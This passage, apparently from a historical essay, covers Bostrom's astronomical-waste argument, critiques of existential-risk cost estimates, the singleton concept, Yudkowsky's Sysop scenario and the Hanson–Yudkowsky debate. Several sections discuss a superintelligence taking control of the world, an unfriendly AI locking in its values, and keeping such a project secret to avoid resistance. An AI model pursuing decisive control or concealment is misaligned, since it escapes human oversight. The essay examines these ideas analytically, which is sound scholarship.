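So far, the paper seems to give utilitarians, who hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, an overwhelming reason to settle space quickly. But humanity might never settle it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could change the date of settlement only by years or decades, so delay would lose a minute fraction of the value, whereas extinction would lose all the possible value.

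A simple model shows the size of the difference. Suppose that the resources stay usable for T years and yield value at a steady rate, and that humanity reaches them with probability p. After a delay of d years the expected value is proportional to

p × (T − d).

If T is a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the value. Raising p by one percentage point gains at least that much. Bostrom therefore estimated that a one-point cut in existential risk was worth a delay of "over 10 million years". A longer delay is worth accepting when humanity's chances are worse. If p is 50%, for example, one extra point raises the expected value by 2%, which makes up for a delay of nearly 20 million years.

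On the same assumptions, a one-year delay loses only a billionth of the future. Bostrom concluded that even the slightest change in the probability of settlement matters more than any change in its date. He told utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Although the paper's title refers to the cost of delay, many people now use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* gives examples from Shulman and others, and suggests calling that larger loss "astronomical stakes". The drift in meaning is understandable, since the paper's practical conclusion concerns extinction.

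### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's argument required that future lives be worth living, which he considered a modest assumption about a civilisation able to cross space. It also required that a person's welfare count no less because many others are happy or because that person lives later. Most importantly, it required that creating an additional happy person be good in itself. Bostrom did not assume that welfare consists of pleasure, and thought the conclusion would also hold for people who valued noble character, meaningful relationships or self-expression.

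Bostrom believed that his conclusion could hold under some discounting of future goods. It could not hold under the kind economists commonly use, in which value shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. The Virgo Supercluster is so wide that settling it would take many millions of years. At a discount rate of just 0.01% a year, a century's worth of 10³⁸ lives beginning a million years from now would count for less than one life today. Whether to discount at all is therefore one of the main points of disagreement. Yudkowsky has argued against discounting lives merely because they lie in the future, though he accepts that people should allow for the chance that the future never arrives.

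The argument also rests on the empirical premise that nobody else will use the resources. Bostrom chose the supercluster partly because the larger the region, the less certain it is that aliens will not have settled parts of it first. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) suggested that people who had not thought carefully about the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens) might overestimate how much of the universe was already taken. He took Bostrom's paper to imply that anyone whose ethics were not wholly selfish or very parochial should direct their philanthropy mainly to preventing extinction.

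### What a person-affecting view concludes

Many people reject the premise that creating happy people is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, roughly those who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so the people who would have lived in distant galaxies lose nothing by never existing. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "further-loss" views, on which extinction is bad partly because of what would have come afterwards, from "equivalence" views, on which it is bad only in how it comes about, including the deaths it involves. Bostrom's main argument requires a further-loss view.

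Bostrom devoted the last part of his paper to people who disagreed with him because they held a person-affecting view. He argued that if nobody then alive would live to enjoy the resources of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should therefore treat existential risk as very important, but might do more good by working on something else.

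The answer changes if some people now living might live long enough to benefit, perhaps because superintelligence or nanotechnology ends ageing. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. The benefit could be enormous if people can keep turning extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, though he granted that extra resources might bring less and less benefit, as money does for the very rich. Speed then becomes a serious moral aim again, because a person with these beliefs has to weigh the danger of dying in a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

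### Yudkowsky's reasons for haste

Yudkowsky's early case for the Singularity rested partly on saving people already alive. In January 2001 he told the Extropians list that one of its main moral purposes was to stop the "150,000 lives/day planetary death rate", and that he had held this view since first hearing the word "Singularity". By then he accepted that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra work, yet he had brought his expected date forward from 2025 to 2008. A year earlier, in *SITE*, his announcement of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had given 2010 as the target, provided work began soon.

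Yudkowsky was also already familiar with the size of the stakes. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised April 2001) describes a possible future in which every human being could keep growing in mind and ability forever. It defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. His hopes in these texts are mostly for people who already exist, and the texts contain nothing like Bostrom's count of the people who might come to exist.

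How much delay is acceptable depends enormously on which people count. Suppose a superintelligence would end all death and each death counts equally. In 2001, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved an expected 60 million of the six billion people then alive. At 150,000 deaths a day, the same number would have died during a delay of 400 days, so someone moved mainly by the daily death toll could reasonably refuse to wait much more than a year. Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years for the same cut in risk.

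Yudkowsky also favored haste because he feared that humanity would destroy itself first, a concern Bostrom's argument did not address. The forum post *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces an early text in which he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of reaching the Singularity. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and considered 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off. He said this was why he was "not being picky" about the kind of Singularity he would accept.

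The paper therefore gave the institute a strong reason to stop treating the daily death toll as decisive, but was not by itself a reason to slow down. It also came too late to have prompted Yudkowsky's change of mind, which he dates to late 2002. He might have seen an earlier draft, but there is no sign that he did. Bostrom thanked Hanson, Ćirković and three philosophers for their comments, but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

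By 2006 the institute was defending its work in terms much closer to Bostrom's. In an exchange in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a questioner asked why people who feared the Singularity were trying to hasten it. The institute answered that it wanted to do work that made Friendly AI more likely. This fits the 2003 paper well, but it also fits what Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI since 2001.

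### Salamon's calculation

Anna Salamon, a member of the institute's staff, presented the best-known estimate of the value of its work at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The summit was held in New York on 3–4 October, and her talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation" (Ross, *Singularity Summit 2009*, 2009). She urged people to write down rough estimates before deciding what to do with their time and money, and used AI as her example.

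In *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong contributor restated Salamon's inputs and added his own. He thought her figures suited a world in which intelligence is conceptually clean, while his were for a world of "messy" AI, built by trial and error as well as by proof.

| Probability | Salamon | "Messy" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI, if nothing else kills us first | 80% | 70% |
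| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 80% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 20% |
| All four together | about 7.7% | about 3.4% |

Salamon rounded the result to 7% and multiplied it by about seven billion lives, which gives roughly 500 million lives in expectation. She told the audience that $100 of funding, or half a day of a person's time, would save "something like 800 lives". These figures are consistent if the whole effort costs a little over $60 million. A reporter who attended for The New Atlantis (2009) found the estimates silly and guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending, when it was her estimate of the chance that current work would save the world. The reporter also noted that she closed by asking people to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

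Salamon's calculation counted only the people alive at the time, so it did not depend on astronomical waste, and even a person-affecting utilitarian could have accepted it. Even so, the stakes looked large enough to justify a donation. Cosmic stakes did appear elsewhere in the institute's reasoning. Yudkowsky, defending his own pay, wrote that future intergalactic civilisations would look back on paying him less as incredibly stupid.

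The weakest part of the estimate is the 30% chance that current work makes the difference, because Salamon had no record of similar projects to base it on. Commenters on the LessWrong post complained that the numbers were made up, and one called the 80% chance that AI would kill us "entirely devoid of content". The post's author worried that work on clean AI might discourage research into making messy AI safe, so a donation to the institute could do harm if AI turned out to be messy. The estimate multiplies four probabilities of success, so it leaves out any chance of making things worse.

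### Lives saved per dollar

People on LessWrong argued for years about Salamon's figure of 800 lives saved per $100, usually quoted as "8 lives per dollar". In 2009 GiveWell expected VillageReach, a health charity, to save lives for under $1,000 each, so the institute appeared thousands of times more effective.

One commenter defended the number by converting it back into a probability: saving eight lives in expectation requires only about a one-in-a-billion chance of averting human extinction. At that rate, doubling the budget of an organisation of the institute's size for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction, which he did not find obviously crazy. The claim is easier to judge as a probability, but the 1 in 2,000 figure is still a guess.

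Another contributor chose figures that he considered far too pessimistic, including a one-in-a-billion chance that anyone ever creates human-level AI. He counted future people as well as present ones, and still found that giving $1 a year would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives. Critics replied that he had made up the numbers, applied no discount rate and treated creating a life as equivalent to saving one. One of them wrote that, by that standard, paying women to have more babies would also save lives. This version of the argument depends on astronomical waste, so it faces all the objections to Bostrom's premises that Salamon's version avoids.

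Some contributors tried to replace such guesses with quantities that people could investigate. The post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* based its estimate on the chance that someone creates AI, the fraction of researchers a hundred good papers would persuade to take safety seriously, and the cost of writing one such paper, which people could at least find out.

Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but had also said that the bargain seemed robust. After the critic Alexander Kruel publicised the figure in 2013, Muehlhauser disagreed that the bargain was robust. Salamon then wrote that the question now seemed more complicated to her, and that her estimate of what a donation could achieve was lower, "though still high".

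### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward. Critics of the Singularity Institute accused it of making the same kind of argument, with space settlement in place of heaven. The comparison is a somewhat fair criticism of Bostrom's paper, since he held that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settlement outweighs everything else.

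Yudkowsky took the problem seriously and had named a version of it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, yet someone who simply multiplies the probability by the number of lives seems obliged to pay.

Yudkowsky did not think that concern about AI relied on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. In 2009 he argued that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is minute and equally minute possibilities, such as a god who punishes believers, point the other way, not because the reward is large. A large reward with a substantial probability has neither flaw. In 2013 he rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts as a reason to work on existential risk. He reasoned that with so many powerful technologies on the way, anyone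 working on something with only a tiny chance of mattering should be able to find something with a better chance.

His reply works for AI risk as a whole, because a person who puts the risk at several per cent is not relying on tiny probabilities. It is less decisive for an individual donation, which might have a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome. Small chances can still add up, as votes do in an election, if everyone's contributions together make a large difference. One LessWrong commenter doubted that they would. He guessed that even unlimited funding could reduce total existential risk by only about 1%, and he distrusted human judgement about probabilities that small. Another replied that hardly anyone could be 97% confident of having so little control over the future.

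### GiveWell's objection to the estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to relying on such calculations even when the probabilities in them are not tiny. GiveWell had taken an interest in the LessWrong community in 2010, partly because many people in the community thought analytically about how to do the most good. In 2011 Karnofsky argued that donors should combine each explicit estimate of expected value with their prior expectation of how much good a charity usually does, giving rougher estimates less weight, rather than take the estimates at face value.

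In his model the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A calculation then puts a charity's value at X, with a standard error also equal to X, so the estimate is about as uncertain as it is large. The combined estimate is

X ÷ (1 + X²).

When X is 1, this comes to 0.5. When X is 1,000, it comes to about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, the donor expects less good from a larger claim, because the uncertainty grows with the size of the claim. If 8 lives per dollar was a very rough guess, a donor with this prior should have largely ignored it.

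The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes values far from the average almost impossible. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar argument against the figure, saying that anyone's prior should give a low probability to so large an effect. The reply was that small efforts do have disproportionate effects in some worlds, and that such worlds do not look so unlikely from the outside. If a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, a bell curve is the wrong prior and the adjustment should be much smaller. Karnofsky's demand for better evidence still holds in that case, because donors would need some way to tell those few projects from the many that only claim to be among them.

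Karnofsky applied the same scepticism to the institute in a long critique on LessWrong in May 2012, where he did not accept that high stakes could substitute for evidence that its work would help. In a January 2014 discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, published as Open Philanthropy's *conversation on existential risk* (2014), he said the claim that colonising the stars would produce some enormous number of lives was very contentious and a matter of guesswork. He preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, and saw little importance in distinguishing them sharply from existential risks.

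### Whether the benefits would last

Bostrom's ten-million-year figure is based on the assumption that if humanity survives the present danger, the benefit continues for a billion years. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has examined how much the argument depends on the benefit lasting. Some later event, such as another catastrophe that destroys humanity, might make today's action irrelevant. If such an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, an action's effect lasts about 1,000 years on average.

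Tarsney compared efforts to reduce existential risk with efforts to help people now. He found that the case for the far future looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, partly because a civilisation that spreads through space keeps growing. On some reasonable views of the world, though, most of that expected value comes from very small probabilities of enormous success. This raises the worry about Pascal's wager again, now over how long the benefits last and how far civilisation spreads.

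David Thorstad, also a philosopher, has shown that pessimism about risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk while leaving every later century as dangerous as before adds f × v. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. The gain does not depend on r, because a higher risk means more danger to remove now but also a shorter future to protect.

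Thorstad has also objected to quoting reductions in risk over the whole of the future, as Bostrom did, because a reduction that sounds small, such as one percentage point, may require making civilisation almost perfectly safe for an immense period. A billion years contains ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even a 1% chance of surviving them all, the average risk per century must fall below about one in two million.

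The usual defence is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the danger is high but will later fall to almost nothing. Surviving the next century would then secure most of the future, and something like Bostrom's arithmetic would apply again. Thorstad finds the arguments for this hypothesis weak. The Singularity Institute had a particular reason to believe it, because it expected a Friendly superintelligence to deal with the other dangers. A commenter on *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* wrote that successful AI would also solve every other existential risk. Anyone who shares that expectation has an answer to Thorstad, but its strength depends on the evidence that such a machine is possible and would stay in control.

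### Bostrom's return to the question of delay

Bostrom has since examined the case for speed in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), taking the person-affecting stance he discussed in the last part of the 2003 paper. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some radical medical advance. His models allow for progress in safety research, differences in quality of life, and the possibility that each extra year of life matters less than the one before. They suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an even earlier date.

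His simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, and finds that launching increases life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to about 97%. This figure assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it if catastrophe is avoided. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40. For many settings of his fuller models, he recommends a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full.

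The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring a rush and called its accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A LessWrong critic wrote that the paper amounted to a list of justifications for the few people who would accept a deal that killed 97% of humans to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom answered that 97% was only the level of risk below which life expectancy would rise under the model's assumptions, and that calling that level acceptable would be highly misleading. He did not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

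Another commenter welcomed the paper but expected LessWrong to receive it badly. In the commenter's view, it broke a taboo by pointing out that a pause in AI development could delay medical progress and so harm billions of living people. In 2001 Yudkowsky had counted preventing deaths among the main moral reasons for the Singularity.

The 2026 paper does not withdraw the 2003 argument, which mainly addressed people who value creating future lives. In the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from that impersonal point of view, with the aim of minimising existential risk. He put this off to avoid making the text even longer, and warned that it "might never get done".

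## The singleton

The Singularity Institute hoped that a Friendly superintelligence would deal with every other danger to humanity. To do so, it would have to be able to enforce its decisions everywhere, with no rival strong enough to stop it. Bostrom calls anything in that position a "singleton". He was using the term by 1998, two years before the institute existed, and Yudkowsky took part in the discussions where it came up.

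### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a singleton as having one agency at the top with at least two powers. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. The universe could contain many singletons, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

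The definition leaves open who or what makes the decisions. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it took over. Bostrom also included arrangements with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count the cultures and their values together as one agency. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect cheats. Once enough people followed the code, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

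A singleton could contain people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone.

According to Bostrom, these arrangements all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party pursues its own interest and all end up worse off. His examples include arms races and a race to settle space that burns up the resources the settlers are competing for. He also worried that one state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Such a group might itself become a singleton, so this danger is a reason to form a fairer one beforehand.

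The main danger is that the singleton turns out to be bad. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggested that a good one might deliberately preserve different kinds of society within itself to reduce the danger. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be harmful and risky while other powers were still able to resist.

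Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought this more likely true than not. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, since the break-up of the European empires in the twentieth century greatly increased the number of independent states. His argument from technology is stronger. An agency with a large enough lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop others from catching up, and good enough surveillance might then make its rule permanent. He noted that cryptography could hinder some kinds of singleton by making central control harder.

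### The evolutionary argument

In the appendix to "Existential Risks", Bostrom gave another reason for wanting a singleton: it might prevent a whimper, the slow loss of what we value. He noted that uploaded minds and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve far faster than humans do. Some of them, whom he called the "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on activities that brought no economic return. Others would put everything into growth.

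A small difference in growth rates is enough to shrink the hobbyists' share of resources greatly over time. If the two types start with equal resources, and the hobbyists' resources grow by 9% a year while their competitors' grow by 10%, the hobbyists hold about 29% of the total after 100 years and about 1% after 500.

If property rights were secure, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Bostrom thought even this might be an existential disaster, because types of mind that we do not value could come to control nearly everything. He also doubted that anyone could enforce property rights almost perfectly across cosmic distances, and without secure rights the hobbyists might die out.

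As a remedy, Bostrom proposed changing what evolution rewards, for example by taxing those who have no hobbies. But a society that refused to impose the tax would outgrow the societies that did. He concluded that the remedy might work only if there was a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

He offered this reasoning as a "suggestive narrative" and did not claim to have proved it. It fails if the activities we value turn out to be useful, as play presumably was for early primates. A patient hobbyist might also avoid this outcome by putting everything into growth at first and taking up hobbies once the competition was over. The argument still gives a reason, unrelated to war, for wanting a singleton, and it reached the Singularity Institute's wider circle. In autumn 2004 Bostrom told the SL4 list that he had finished a longer essay on the subject, which had been half-written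 since 2001. Michael Wilson, a list member, replied that it covered much of what he had been trying to convey.

### Bostrom's use of the word before 2001

The idea of the singleton predates Bostrom's 2005 note, which a journal published in 2006. Bostrom described the note as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002, but the word appears in archived mailing-list posts from before 2002.

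On 8 September 1998 Yudkowsky speculated about superintelligences that leave our universe and mentioned Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom assumed that this referred to his singleton thesis and corrected the description, saying that a singleton could choose to allow fierce competition inside itself. He defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and standards it set for itself. His thesis was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future", which he had weakened to "eventually" by 2005.

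Bostrom was also developing related ideas under other names. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he suggested that civilisations like ours might have only a few possible long-run "tracks". In his illustration, either of two religions could dominate the Earth, use new technology to secure its hold, and then remake as much of the cosmos as it could to suit its values.

In November 1998 Bostrom told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition. He added that Yudkowsky thought what happened after the Singularity could "take care of itself". Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that human choices beforehand might decide which one came about. This was close to the concern that later became Friendly AI, and Bostrom raised it with Yudkowsky's circle about two years before Yudkowsky began to give up his faith in benevolent superintelligence. In his later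 account of changing his mind, Yudkowsky does not credit the exchange, so it is unclear whether Bostrom persuaded anyone.

### The Sysop Scenario

The Singularity Institute's version of the singleton was called the "Sysop", short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer system. Yudkowsky (2000) described a "Sysop Mind" in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* on 12 March 2000, four months before the institute's founding. He was arguing with a list member who expected any powerful mind to treat all others as threats. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would let everyone upload and improve themselves while preventing them from harming one another. It would have to stay more intelligent than anyone it supervised. People might have to act on the outside world through a "Sysop API", a fixed set of requests that the machine would carry out unless they conflicted with its goals.

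By September Yudkowsky was using the phrase "Sysop Scenario" and had ruled out human control of such a system. He thought it was too much power for any person or group, including "an entire planetary group of humans", because even benevolent people were not clever enough to use it. His position excludes the world republic that Bostrom later gave as an example of a singleton.

The scenario had its own section in the Friendly AI draft that the institute circulated on 18 April 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. In the finished version, dated June, he developed the scenario from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He thought such a world would face one of two problems, depending on whether attack or defence was stronger at the limits of technology.

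If attack was stronger than defence, a single aggressor could destroy everyone else. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of new superintelligences to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of meeting none is about 37% after a hundred and less than 1% after five hundred. If defence was stronger, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a "hell polis", where a ruling class created and tortured trillions of victims.

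Yudkowsky therefore thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become the single underlying operating system for the solar system and, later, for all of human space. Communities could still live by their own rules on top of it. Someone who disliked interference might notice the Sysop only when he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky also sketched a property system in which each of the six billion people then alive could receive an equal share of the solar system. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough resources to live on.

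Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards argument assumes that the earlier, well-behaved superintelligences cannot jointly prevent a dangerous one from emerging. If they could, and could also keep the peace among themselves, their alliance might meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The argument is therefore a stronger case for some form of global enforcement than for a single machine.

The Sysop is one kind of singleton, because no one could threaten it and it would control the basic rules of its domain. With Bostrom's more general term, people can compare the Sysop with a world government or a self-enforcing moral code, and ask whether those would solve the same problems at less risk. The term also covers an unfriendly AI that takes over, which would have the Sysop's power without its goals. Unlike the general term, the Sysop Scenario described what the agency would do. Bostrom drew on that work in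 2002, citing the Friendly AI draft when he gave "a friendly superintelligence" as an example of a singleton.

### Objections on the Extropians list

Sandberg attacked the scenario on the list in August 2001, opening with "Stable states are dead states". He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters would happen and people would develop countermeasures. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everyone wants. An AI in that role would have to process about as much information as the rest of society. As society grew more complex, the AI would have to limit that growth or spend most of its resources on monitoring. Sandberg also expected critics to say that transhumanists wanted "a computer to rule the world".

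Brian Atkins answered for the institute's side by comparing the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop had to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being it supervised, and could place copies of itself wherever they were needed. He also thought Sandberg had as much to prove as he did, because a great many people might die in a future left to chance. Atkins had a fair point about the harm disasters could do, but he did not fully answer the worry about information, because many copies of a Sysop would still have to watch everyone.

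Atkins also told Sandberg that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier. The new term, he said, was "Transition Guide", Yudkowsky's name for a Friendly AI that would guide humanity through the Singularity and decide for itself whether to become a Sysop. But the June document still contained the Sysop scenario, and Atkins was still defending it.

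In December 2001 Yudkowsky also defended the idea of a singleton, but insisted that it was a prediction and that the first Friendly superintelligence would make the decision. He complained that names such as "Custodian" and "Steward" made people imagine a human ruler. He wrote that the "singleton substrate" would have no interest in anyone's sexual habits. He was using Bostrom's word for his own idea three months before "Existential Risks" appeared in a journal, so he did not learn the word from the published paper.

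### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If one machine holds that much power, someone has to decide what goals it should have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine's first task should be to work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated this with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The AI would apply the same kind of reasoning to moral questions and to everyone alive.

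Where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, the machine would act on them. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should fail safely and visibly.

Yudkowsky did not use the word "singleton" in this proposal, but it makes most sense if the AI will be one. An AI with many equally powerful rivals could serve its owner or its customers and leave other people's interests to other AIs. Yudkowsky's plan also required the project to finish before anyone else built a self-improving AI without such safeguards. He wanted to keep the programmers from imposing their own values, and so avoid the bad singleton that Bostrom warned about.

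### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

By 2008 the institute's strategy rested on the inference that if the first superintelligence could stop all others from competing with it, and its goals never changed, those goals would determine the whole future. Almost everything would then depend on what its builders did before they switched it on. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the default outcome as an unfriendly AI that improves itself haphazardly until it is clever enough to protect its values, which then stay fixed forever.

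The inference depends on one project getting far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected this because he thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, which a few deep insights could supply. A small group with the right design could teach its AI with local resources, without needing the rest of the economy. Once the AI could improve itself, its abilities would rise very rapidly, an event he called "FOOM". He thought this rise would still support his argument if it took two years rather than a week.

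Hanson disputed this in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. As an economist, he expected progress to come from many separate improvements, made by many groups that traded with and copied one another. A project with a good idea would benefit from it, but the gains would spread to others before the project could get far ahead of them. Farming and industry had both sped up economic growth enormously without giving their first adopters control of the world. If AI developed in the same way, no single system's goals would determine the future, and law, trade and competition would still matter.

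Hanson also objected to the attempt itself. However fair Yudkowsky's plan might be, he wrote, many people would see the creation of an AI to take over the world as "an act of war against them". If the AI's rise took two years and others noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Another commenter asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals. The difficulty Hanson raised is real, because a project that hides its plan to avoid attack is asking the world to trust people it has never heard of.

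Yudkowsky answered the charge of seizing power by saying that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not behaving like someone who takes it all. He pictured a good superintelligence as one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when it was no longer needed. This is recognisably the Sysop of 2001, although he said he was barred from programming his preference for it into a Friendly AI.

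Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed over whether competition was worth avoiding. Yudkowsky had made his case in *Singletons Rule OK*, posted on 30 November 2008. The LessWrong wiki's summary, quoted in *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, is that people can create a singleton that "won't do nasty things", and that this may be better than endless defence and deterrence among rivals. A commenter on the original post thought Hanson cared more about the total number of worthwhile lives. On that view, a competitive future might be better even if it wasted resources, because a singleton could restrict the population. Yet Bostrom had taken one of his main examples of that waste, the race to burn up the resources of space, from a paper by Hanson.

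The word spread beyond this debate. Muehlhauser (2012) applied it to a novel from 1966. The EA Forum wiki entry edited by Pablo (2022) requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". This is looser than Bostrom's definition, which requires the power to defeat every threat, so a well-coordinated world qualifies as a singleton more easily.

### Concentrated power and many AI systems

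Recent critics of maxipok have returned to Bostrom's original trade-off. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but loses 5% of the future's value, would be a singleton if it had no rivals. If the risk were 10%, refusing the government would be worth 90 units and accepting it would still be worth 95, so accepting would become the better choice. The case for a singleton therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without one and how much of the future's value would be lost under its rule.

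MacAskill and Assadi think different groups may divide the resources of space. If they do, giving one AI good goals would improve only the part of the future it controlled, so the institute's inference from the first superintelligence to the whole future would no longer hold. The agreements that kept the peace between the groups would also matter.

Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post about this change, gives a first-hand account of him proposing a global Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. A lasting ban would have to bind every country able to build a superintelligence, so it would require the kind of global coordination he once expected a superintelligence to provide. States might manage this by treaty without forming a singleton, but they would need a way to detect and stop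 violations.

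## Differential technological development

A lasting ban on superintelligence would need someone able to detect and stop violations everywhere. In 2002 Bostrom doubted that governments could do this for most dangerous technologies, and in section 9.4 of "Existential Risks" he proposed "differential technological development" as a partial substitute. People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to change whether it arrives before or after others. The Singularity Institute was working out a similar policy in the same few weeks of 2001 when Bostrom first presented the paper, so it is unusually hard to say who had the idea first.

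### Why bans leak

Bostrom thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. He was referring to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes enough. The ozone layer, for example, can recover even if a few firms keep making the chemicals that damage it. But a single release of nanobots that can copy themselves in the wild could be terminal, so a ban on those would have to work every time.

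He still saw a use for restrictions. In the preceding section he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision, at a time when destructive replicators were much easier to design than defences against them. He argued that responsible nations should then limit the uses of assemblers, monitor compliance closely and, if persuasion failed, use force against any country that refused to join. The limits would last only until someone had deployed a reliable defence.

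In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. Nielsen also points to ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and a rival might need more than a decade to catch up. This case is compatible with Bostrom's reasoning, because he had limited his claim to technologies without such bottlenecks. But it suggests that governments could slow AI more easily than the nanobots he was worried about, as long as AI depends on specialised chips.

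Bostrom thought people could influence the rate at which technologies develop, and possibly their sequence. He wanted them to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He did not assume that defence would keep up unaided, since Australian researchers had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed half of even the vaccinated mice. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it and so extended its lead over potential enemies.

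### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over a gap of n years is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Change to the schedule | Gap | Total risk |
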